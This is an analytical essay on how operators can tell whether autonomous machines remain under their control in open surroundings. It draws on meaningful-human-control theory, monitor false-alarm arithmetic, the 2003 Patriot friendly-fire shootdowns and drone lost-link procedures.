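# Telling Whether an Autonomous System Is Still Under Its Operator's Control in Unpredictable Surroundings

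## What it means to control an autonomous machine, and why open surroundings hide the answer

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for some time without a human command for each one. Examples include aircraft autopilots, robot lawnmowers, driverless cars, crewless boats and some air-defence weapons, though some of them run on very simple software. Each has an operator, a person or team on board or at a distance who is responsible for the machine's behaviour while it is in use. Because operators are responsible for actions they don't individually choose, they need a way to tell whether the machine is still doing what they want.

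People often cannot tell whether an autonomous machine is still under its operator's control. A drone can fly smoothly in the wrong direction while its operator's screen looks normal. A car that brakes hard on a seemingly empty road alarms its passenger, but it may have braked correctly for a cyclist coming out of a side street. People are more likely to miss a loss of control, or to suspect one that hasn't happened, in an unstructured environment, meaning surroundings whose objects, events and conditions nobody can list or fix in advance, such as a street, a battlefield or the open sea.

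### The four parts of control

An operator controls a machine when they can set its task, see what it is doing, predict what it will do, and change its behavior in time. An operator who lacks any one of these abilities has lost at least some control, even if nobody has noticed and no harm follows.

Any one of the four can be lost while the other three remain. Suppose a robot lawnmower is working in a garden while its owner sits indoors with a phone app.

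- **Setting the goal.** After a software update the app no longer accepts new boundaries. The owner can watch the mower, knows how it behaves and can stop it, but cannot make it mow around the new flowerbed.
- **Observing.** The map in the app freezes. The mower still obeys commands and still follows its programme, and the owner has no idea that it has been pushing against a fence for ten minutes.
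- **Predicting.** The map is live and the stop button works. A garden hose lies across the lawn, and the owner cannot say whether the mower will turn, halt or cut it.
- **Intervening in time.** The owner knows that the mower cuts hoses, sees the hose and taps "stop". The command takes four seconds to travel through the manufacturer's server, and the mower needs three to reach the hose.

The same mower can also worry its owner needlessly. Suppose the owner switches on a setting in April that sends the mower back to its dock when its sensor detects rain, then forgets about it. When the mower later stops halfway across the lawn and returns to the dock because of rain, the owner suspects a fault.

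### What a supervisor needs

A person exercises supervisory control when they watch a machine act by itself and can step in. In June 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose concern is weapons, invited roboticists and computer scientists to Geneva to learn how this works with civilian machines. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which came out of that meeting, gives three conditions for this kind of control. The operator needs situational awareness, which means current knowledge of what the machine is doing and what is happening around it. The operator also needs enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, either a communication link or physical controls.

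That list omits prediction, but the same document includes it under the name "predictive control". To judge when to step in, a supervisor has to know how the machine will behave, which requires knowing what the surroundings will be like. Engineers use supervisory control in outer space and deep under the sea, where signals take too long for more direct control. In most other places, the surroundings change in ways nobody foresees, so the supervisor can only watch and react.

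Even an operator who meets all three conditions may fail. People trust a machine too much, lose track of what it is doing, and shift moral responsibility onto it. Taking over can also be dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the pilot works out what is happening, and a car that stops dead on a busy motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. In 2009, ice crystals obstructed the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew had working controls and several minutes to respond, but never correctly understood what the aircraft was doing.

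The ICRC also distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well one can say what it will do in a particular circumstance. An anti-personnel landmine can be extremely reliable, since it goes off whenever something above a certain weight presses on it. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because its mechanism is well understood. But it is unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns outcomes, because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The same is true of a loitering weapon that circles until it detects a certain kind of radar and then dives at it. Its user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

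Ten thousand hours without a breakdown is evidence that a machine is reliable, but it supports a prediction about tomorrow only if tomorrow resembles those hours. That depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. This is one reason autopilots became dependable so much earlier than driverless cars, because aircraft encounter less in the air than cars do on the road. Software that learns from data also adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, because even its makers may not know how it arrives at an output.

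### Reasons and responsibility

The ICRC's conditions describe what an operator must have, but not what makes the resulting control worth having. Philosophers have taken up that question under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). Meaningful human control requires human involvement to be real and informed, not just formal, but governments have never agreed on what that means in law.

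The most influential account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees somebody collapse in the street and knows he ought to help, but cannot leave the house, doesn't meet the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply both conditions to people and machine together.

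The tracking condition, which is built from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, requires responsiveness to reasons. For example, a television viewer might watch Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switch off and correctly conclude that he has won this year's final. But the viewer had missed a rain interruption, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. An operator whose display has frozen on a picture of a machine holding its course is in the same position. The operator's belief that the machine is under control is correct until the machine turns, but the operator will still hold that belief afterward.

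For a machine to track, its picture of the world must depend on the facts and its behaviour must depend on the reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. One example of a failure is an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and got every new picture right. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

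*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control theory, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking is about whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons, so a person can have a hand on the switch and still lack meaningful control. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if cyclists have separate lanes, so that it never meets one.

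A system may track a person's immediate reasons perfectly and miss the more distant ones (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). For example, a mower might start and stop at every tap but cut down the strip of wildflowers its owner was keeping for the bees.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the machine's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody intends misuse, but because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, the weapon is, on this account, outside meaningful human control even before anyone fires it.

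Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, finds a gap in both conditions. Reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single act, and then it is unclear what a machine that responds to them should do. The account also does not settle whether the responsible person must know the machine's inner logic or only how it usually behaves. Kozlovski grants that the vagueness is deliberate, so that designers can adapt the conditions to each use.

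In practice, an operator cannot confirm tracking from a log alone, because tracking depends on what the machine would have done in other circumstances, and a log shows only what it did. The wolf classifier had no recorded errors, so to find its fault somebody had to think of testing it on a husky in snow.

### Setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by results instead of responsibility, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them when success is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whether or not anyone makes it a goal. The paper derives four requirements for control.

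The people in charge must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. The system needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, selects an action, carries it out and senses again. It also needs "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for a range of responses wide enough to match whatever the surroundings produce. If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit the overall goal well enough.

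Their simplest case is a heating system. In a blizzard it may sense the cold correctly, select full power and deliver it, yet still leave the room freezing because it lacks the capacity. A thermostat that took one reading a year would also fail, however strong the boiler. A strong boiler would fail too if somebody had capped it to save fuel, because control depends on the response the system will actually make. Their example of misalignment is a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for each parcel scanned at the customer's address. A driver scans the barcode at the door and keeps the parcel. The loop runs and the van has enough capacity, but the company records a delivery that the customer never received.

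Chin and colleagues observe that that driver, not the company, is in control. So the question "is it under control?" is incomplete unless it specifies whose control, and over which goal. Chin and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from harm. A truck driver who skids on a wet road, recovers and arrives on time did lose control for a moment. An investigator who counts only crashes will miss such cases.

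The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. A machine that dependably achieves its owner's goals, though nobody understands how, meets Chin and colleagues' condition for control but fails the tracing condition. A machine whose designers understand it completely and accept full responsibility for it meets the tracing condition, but in a storm too strong for its motors it may lack the variety that Chin and colleagues require. Their account is more useful for telling whether a machine is under control at a given moment, because sensors, delays and motor power can be measured. Tracking and tracing explain why a machine can do well on all those measurements even when nobody really directs it.

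### Why open surroundings are the hard case

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon that attacked without supervision on an unstructured battlefield would be outside meaningful control. It would have to distinguish civilians from fighters, and also from civilians who only seem to be taking part in the fighting. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in the home.

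In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot has to move a desk lamp. It has handled lamps and glassware before, but not in this combination, with the lamp's cord running through the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot confirms that its arm will not touch the pitcher, but when it moves the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. Nobody can list all such combinations, and the ICRC adds that testers cannot even know what percentage of the possible outcomes they have covered. Tsai and colleagues also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot whose safety software used camera images to determine where the robot should not go. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Engineers respond by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions for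 which they designed and tested a system, but somebody must then notice when the machine has left it.

Noticing is hard because different true states can produce the same telemetry, the readings that a machine sends to its operator. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, gives this an exact form. An observer sees a stream of readings, either *p* (normal) or *r* (a warning), and never sees the error *e* itself. The observer can diagnose the machine if

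G(*e* → F K P *e*),

which reads: it is always the case that if an error occurs, then eventually the observer knows that it has occurred. Whether this holds depends entirely on what the machine does after the error.

In one of Bollig's machines, every error leads two steps later to a permanent stream of *r*, so the observer soon knows about it. In another, the readings remain *p* forever after the error, so the observer can never tell a faulty run from a healthy one. A third machine always switches to *r* eventually, but it may send *p* for any length of time first. The observer will certainly detect the error, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Bollig also describes a machine that sends an empty reading at the moment of the error, which reveals the fault if the observer was counting. An attacker wants to ensure that the observer can never know that the event took place. Bollig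 calls this reverse of diagnosis opacity.

To report its readings accurately, a monitor therefore needs three verdicts: true, false and "?", which means that the readings so far are consistent with either. Many control panels have only a green light and a red one. If red means "fault detected", the panel shows green for both true and "?".

The operator's information also goes out of date. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is called away while rinsing it. Later someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The task record reads "cleaned", the cloth is folded, and no paint shows, but the cloth may still hold paint. As they put it, passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied a particular representation, on particular evidence, at a particular time. Evidence from five minutes ago is usually still good in a fenced factory cell, but in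 a street it may be useless after two seconds. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who passes one entrance every three minutes. The guard sees the entrance accurately on each pass but can only guess what is happening there in between, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to work in.

### Two ways to be wrong

Judging whether a machine is under control is therefore like a medical test, in that it relies on imperfect evidence and can be wrong in two ways. We can believe the operator has control when it is gone, which is a missed loss, or believe it is gone when the operator still has it, which is a false alarm. The operator's own feeling of control is one such test, but not an especially good one, which is why *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), on partly automated cars, pairs drivers' sense of control with measures of behaviour.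 Another is a runtime monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether the system is within set limits, for instance by running a statistical test on its position readings.

How far should an operator believe an alarm? Suppose that control is absent in 1 minute of every 1,000. The monitor catches 99% of those minutes, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes there are 100 minutes of lost control, and the monitor catches 99. There are also 99,900 minutes in which all is well, and 1% of them gives 999 false alarms. Of 1,098 alarms in total, 99 are right:

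0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

So about 9% of the alarms from this apparently excellent monitor are true. The operator gets about five alarms in an eight-hour shift, and a true one roughly every second shift. People in that position learn to dismiss alarms, usually correctly.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% makes an alarm correct about half the time. If two monitors with the original error rates both sound an alarm, and their errors are independent, the alarm is correct about 91% of the time. Independence is a large assumption, since two monitors that read the same camera fail in the same glare. Open surroundings also make these estimates less reliable, because nobody knows how often operators lose control of a machine in a place where it has never worked. The original 1% false-alarm rate came from tested conditions. If dust or crowds raise it to 5%, an alarm is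 correct about 2% of the time.

With the original figures, the monitor's silence is far more trustworthy than its alarms, since only about 1 silent minute in 99,000 conceals a loss. But that result depends on the 99% catch rate, which probably came from tests on faults that engineers thought to stage. Suppose that half of the real losses leave the telemetry unchanged, as with Bollig's second machine. The monitor would catch none of those, and about 1 silent minute in 2,000 would conceal a loss, some fifty times as many as before, with no visible change on the panel.

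### Nine seconds

A correct alarm is useful only if there is time to act on it. Take a vehicle that moves at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) under a remote operator, and allow some plausible delays:

| Step | Seconds | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 2 | 30 m |
| Understand what it is | 5 | 75 m |
| Give the command | 1 | 15 m |
| Delay on the radio link | 1 | 15 m |
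| Total | 9 | 135 m |

The vehicle covers 135 metres before it begins to respond. Braking adds to that distance, and each second of video delay adds another 15 metres. If an obstacle is 45 metres ahead, this operator cannot intervene in time and so lacks control in the fourth sense, however good the screen and the stop button are. To restore that control without changing anything else, the vehicle would have to slow to less than 5 metres a second.

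The vehicle covers more than half of the distance while the operator is working out what is happening, so a faster radio link would help little. The operator also cannot simply stop the vehicle at every alarm, because with the monitor described above, ten out of eleven stops would be unnecessary, and each stop on a fast road carries its own risk. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that an alert always comes early enough for a person to intervene before the attack. Where human intervention is neither possible nor safe, it suggests built-in fail-safes that act without waiting for the operator. The fail-safe's response must also suit the situation. A robot can detect the danger correctly and still have no safe response left, which Tsai and colleagues count as a separate route to failure.

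## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, on the night of 22 March, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. Both times, the operators believed an enemy missile was coming in. In the second case, the officer who triggered the launch apparently meant only to prepare for one.

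### What the operators see and decide

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a crewed control station. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery's computers calculate the height, speed and course of whatever the radar detects, and use these to tell aircraft from missiles and friends from enemies. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen. In a battle, two operators watch identical displays and confirm targets together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The second operator may therefore catch a mistake by the first, but has no separate view of the sky to check the computer against.

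The battery also sends out an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used both an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The computer treats the lack of an answer as one sign of an enemy, but a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken or the battery lacks the right codes.

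John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied its crews after the war. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

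Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is far more crowded and objects are much harder to identify, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence its decisions. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles flew too fast for semi-automatic operation, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army became convinced that it worked. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that Patriots had shot down no more than 4 of 47 Scuds, so the Army's confidence was based partly on interceptions that had not happened.

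### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The table follows the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It gives the time of the hit in local time, which was 23:48 on 22 March in Britain.

| Time | What the Patriot crew saw | What was true | Missing part of control |
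|---|---|---|---|
| Before the encounter | A watch for ballistic missiles | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, and it had no Mode 1 codes | Observing |
| About a minute before the decision to fire | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight at the battery | The Tornado was starting its descent to base | Observing |
| During that minute | No reply to the IFF signal | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power | Observing |
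| Decision to fire | The same symbol | The flight path was about to change, and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft | Predicting |
| 02:48, 23 March | A hit | The missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both crew | Changing in time |

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar, so the symbol meant that the crew were the target. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The computer's definition of such a missile was very broad because programmers had based it on the many types in use around the world. The board of inquiry thought the programmers should have narrowed it to the known threat from Iraq. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which promotes such systems, stresses that the Tornado was descending much more steeply than in a normal landing. The board found that its pilot had followed the published speed and height procedures.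 Both can be true because whoever wrote those procedures hadn't taken the Patriot batteries into account.

The Tornado's crew also received no warning. A ground check before engine start had found the Mode 4 transponder working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any signal during the mission. Some power failures produced no cockpit alert. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

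Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had. The British board put it at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. A minute might have been enough to call headquarters through the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links, but ten seconds would barely cover the steps in the time budget above. The board's figure seems better, because the board had American witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions the time in passing.

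A person approved this launch. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could still have intervened by holding fire, but they had no evidence independent of the computer's classification. They would have seen the same symbol and heard the same silence if the object had been a real missile, so the launch fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

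### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. But the command to return a launcher to "ready", ordinarily a preparatory one, became the last step before a launch.

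On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The first two steps below come from Central Command's findings, as given in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley is the source for the order that followed. The last step comes from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of an NBC report, which relays what Navy officials told White's father.

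| Step | What the operators saw or meant | What was true | Missing part of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | One battery detects an Iraqi missile and alerts the battalion's command centre | There was no missile | Observing |
| Seconds later | A second battery, nearer the front, detects a missile and concludes that it is the target | The second detection was also false | Observing |
| The order | The tactical director at the command centre has the launchers brought to ready, as a preparation | The batteries were in automatic mode, so "ready" meant "fire" | Predicting |
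| The launch | Two interceptors leave | White saw two flashes and tried to evade, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds | Changing in time |

The accounts disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false track, with no real object behind it. In his version, the interceptors flew towards the false track, switched on their own seekers and found the F/A-18, which "was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, combined parts of both accounts. He suggested to MIT Technology Review that some batteries stood so close together that they picked up each other's radar signals, and that their computers then matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft nearby.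 Postol also thought that the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had changed course so much to reach the jets.

If Postol is right, the Army's own equipment was the part of the surroundings that nobody had planned for. John Pike, a defence analyst, told the same magazine that the Army had never trained with so many batteries so close to other radars. Postol's explanation would also mean that a second report added little evidence, because two radars that suffer the same interference do not give independent alarms. Yet Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

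Central Command and Hawley also differ on the order. In the Post's account, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the NBC version, which fits Hawley's story better, it ordered the battery to "launch status", in breach of proper procedure. Hawley adds that the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley attributed that recommendation to hindsight bias, and Central Command decided against any punishment.

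### Trust and boredom

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to establish vigilance at the right time when the job is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

Investigators traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but crews weren't trained to expect this. The Army taught them to believe in "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley calls the result automation bias, in which people rely on a machine more than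 is warranted, and so monitor it poorly and accept what it recommends.

People are also bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, and operators who seldom intervene lose the skill to do so. When something goes wrong, they notice late and must work out what is happening before they can act. Training could have helped, but the Army had shortened it after 1991 and put less experienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of judgement. American rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience, having anyone at the console, skilled or not, was often enough to satisfy them. In his view, an automated weapon is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained.

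Hawley has a stake in this explanation, since he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. An interview study done afterwards also can't show how much each cause contributed. But other evidence supports his account. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. People who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, independently reached much the same view of the crews.

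The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that took place.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days the board examined, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer had mistaken just 1 in 1,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have shown 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, so a missile symbol would have been correct 18% of the time. With 900 real missiles and the same error rate, it would have been correct about 96% of the time. Crews trained to expect many missiles would therefore trust the symbol far too much when there were few,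 even if the software worked equally well in both situations.

### Rare failures and 41,000 flights

The US and four allies fielded about 60 Patriot batteries, up to 40 of them American and 22 allied. US units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. The two friendly-fire engagements made up 18% of the total, a rate the Army called unacceptable, and amounted to about one in every 20,500 flights.

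Nobody could have foreseen the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns from either figure. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If all 60 batteries had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. If each observation carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one shootdown would be about 91%, yet a trial of 10,000 observations would have a 99% chance of showing none. Real failures also cluster, since a dead transponder answers no battery and interference can affect several radars at once.

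People had foreseen this kind of accident. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communication problems in telling friend from foe. White named Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003). Hawley recalls that a senior member of the Army's investigation told him his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. He writes that specialists like himself can predict very well what kinds of error a system will produce, but hardly at all when or how many. Such predictions were not enough for an operator who had one minute to judge whether a particular symbol was an error.

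### Damage before anyone can step in

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, uses the shootdowns in a wider argument that the important measure is a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. That depends on its firepower, speed and reach, and on how long the correction takes. Scharre dates the Tornado's loss to 24 March, which the British inquiry contradicts.

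Scharre compares weapons that could all carry the same faulty seeker for finding enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. If it hits the wrong thing, the operator can decide not to fire another. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. Every drone with the same software might do so at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

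The Patriot shootdowns support part of Scharre's argument. Only one aircraft was lost each time, and commanders changed the rules before the next incident, although the first change helped cause the second shootdown. The Patriot crew wrongly approved firing at the Tornado, but Scharre grants that a person often can't prevent the first failure and mainly limits what follows. The cases provide little evidence about his worst outcome, since neither battery kept firing. They also weaken his claim about human variety. People who have learned the same drills and look at the same icons may well make the same mistake, as they did at the two batteries and the command centre on 2 April.

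The case for automation is also practical, because a ballistic missile can arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the defence, and a large salvo could overwhelm any crew. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a nearly autonomous system, and he warns that operators who trust it too little could also lose the battle. Scharre's semi-automatic alternative limits the harm from a wrong shot, but waiting for approval during a mass attack could let real missiles through.

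The batteries that shot down White were operating under a compromise that allowed automatic fire only against ballistic missiles. This did not protect him, because it relied on the same classification that had gone wrong. Such a rule is only as reliable as the evidence that the target is a missile, so the crews most needed a second source of evidence, such as a data link to other radars.

### What the Army changed

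After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this impractical because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. However, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017. Commanders also told pilots to use the more dependable unencrypted IFF, according to The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles*. In Britain, the reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

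The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The control prevents a launch until an operator explicitly consents. Standby was supposed to do the same, but switching to "ready" was in effect an order to fire, which wasn't obvious to operators. Training now includes cases like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the computer's classification.

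Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems. Hawley, who had watched the tests, disagreed a year later. In a 2006 trial of software meant to fix the faults, crews still shot down friendly aircraft, and similar incidents recurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still changed jobs before they mastered operating the Patriot.

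The problem extends beyond Patriot. The crew of the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg later mistook a Navy jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and the ship's command centre couldn't correct this. The carrier group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came from its military lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile.

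## Drones that fly on after the radio link is lost

Unlike the Patriot crews, whose consoles worked throughout, a drone's operator can lose the picture and the controls at the same time, because both depend on a radio link that a hill, a fault or an enemy jammer can break. This happens so often that designers decide in advance what the aircraft will do when it loses the link.

When the radio link is lost, the operator can no longer see what the drone is doing or change it, which are two of the four parts of control. If the drone carries out its programmed response, the other two remain, because it is still doing what the operator chose and the operator can predict where it will go. If it does something else, the operator has lost all four. The operator can't tell from the screen which has happened, because it is blank in both cases.

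### When a link counts as lost

A radio link often weakens gradually before it fails. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, compares this to a phone call on a train entering a long tunnel. Some speech gets through, but too little for a conversation, and the call drops some time later. It is hard to say exactly when the caller lost the connection.

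Aviation rules use a time limit to decide when a drone's radio link is lost. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets standards that countries copy into their own law, as in the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), in force since 26 November 2026. A link is "nominal" while the pilot can manage the flight safely and in time. It is "interrupted" if it drops out, becomes intermittent, lags too much or garbles data. If the interruption lasts longer than a set "decision time", the link is lost. An ICAO working paper from 2020 suggested decision times of 30 seconds near airports and 240 seconds elsewhere.

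Choosing a decision time involves the same two errors as setting an alarm threshold. Aircraft will abandon their missions over brief dropouts if the time is too short, and will fly on for some distance with nobody in charge if it is too long. The simulated drone in Fern, Rorie and Shively's *UAS Contingency Management* cruises at 110 knots, so it covers about 1.7 kilometres in 30 seconds and 13.6 kilometres in 240 seconds.

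Small drones use much the same logic. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, a drone under manual control keeps flying on the last known stick position until a timer runs out. By default, it then holds its position for some seconds to let the user notice and take over before it starts the programmed response. An owner can also set the drone to hold without a failsafe alarm, which suits one person running several drones. This avoids some needless alarms but makes a real problem easier to miss.

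A drone's radio link can fail in one direction and keep working in the other. The U.S. Air Force investigated the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, whose crew lost the uplink three seconds after it touched down. The crew heard a loud beep, saw a red warning, and watched the camera view change from daylight to infrared. They were evidently still receiving video although their commands no longer reached the drone.

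### What the drone does next

Most lost-link procedures are built from a few responses:

| Response | What the drone does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Flies the rest of its planned route | Controllers must keep clearing other aircraft out of its way |
| Hold | Hovers or circles | Fuel or battery runs down while it waits |
| Return | Flies back to base or another set point | It may turn round in busy airspace |
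| Land | Comes down where it is | There may be a road or water underneath |
| Terminate | Stops its motors or releases a parachute | Nobody chooses where it falls |

Designers combine several responses to a lost link. In the sequence that Sakakeeny and colleagues describe for large drones, the aircraft first changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. It then usually keeps to its route for a set period so that controllers can move other traffic, and only afterwards diverts, holds or continues. Predictability is important because controllers cannot give the drone instructions. According to *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, the US Army's Shadow drone stays inside its assigned airspace and has an emergency parachute that works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground.

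Fern and colleagues tested how much such a drone disrupts air traffic. Twelve retired controllers managed a busy simulated sector near Los Angeles with one drone in it. When the drone lost its link, it turned back after one or eight minutes in some runs and kept to its course in others. The researchers found no significant effect on safety, traffic flow or workload compared with runs in which nothing went wrong. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small effect. The controllers had also heard beforehand what drones generally do after losing a link, and this one always did what its designers had programmed. The experiment therefore supports the view that a lost link is manageable as long as the drone follows its programmed procedure.

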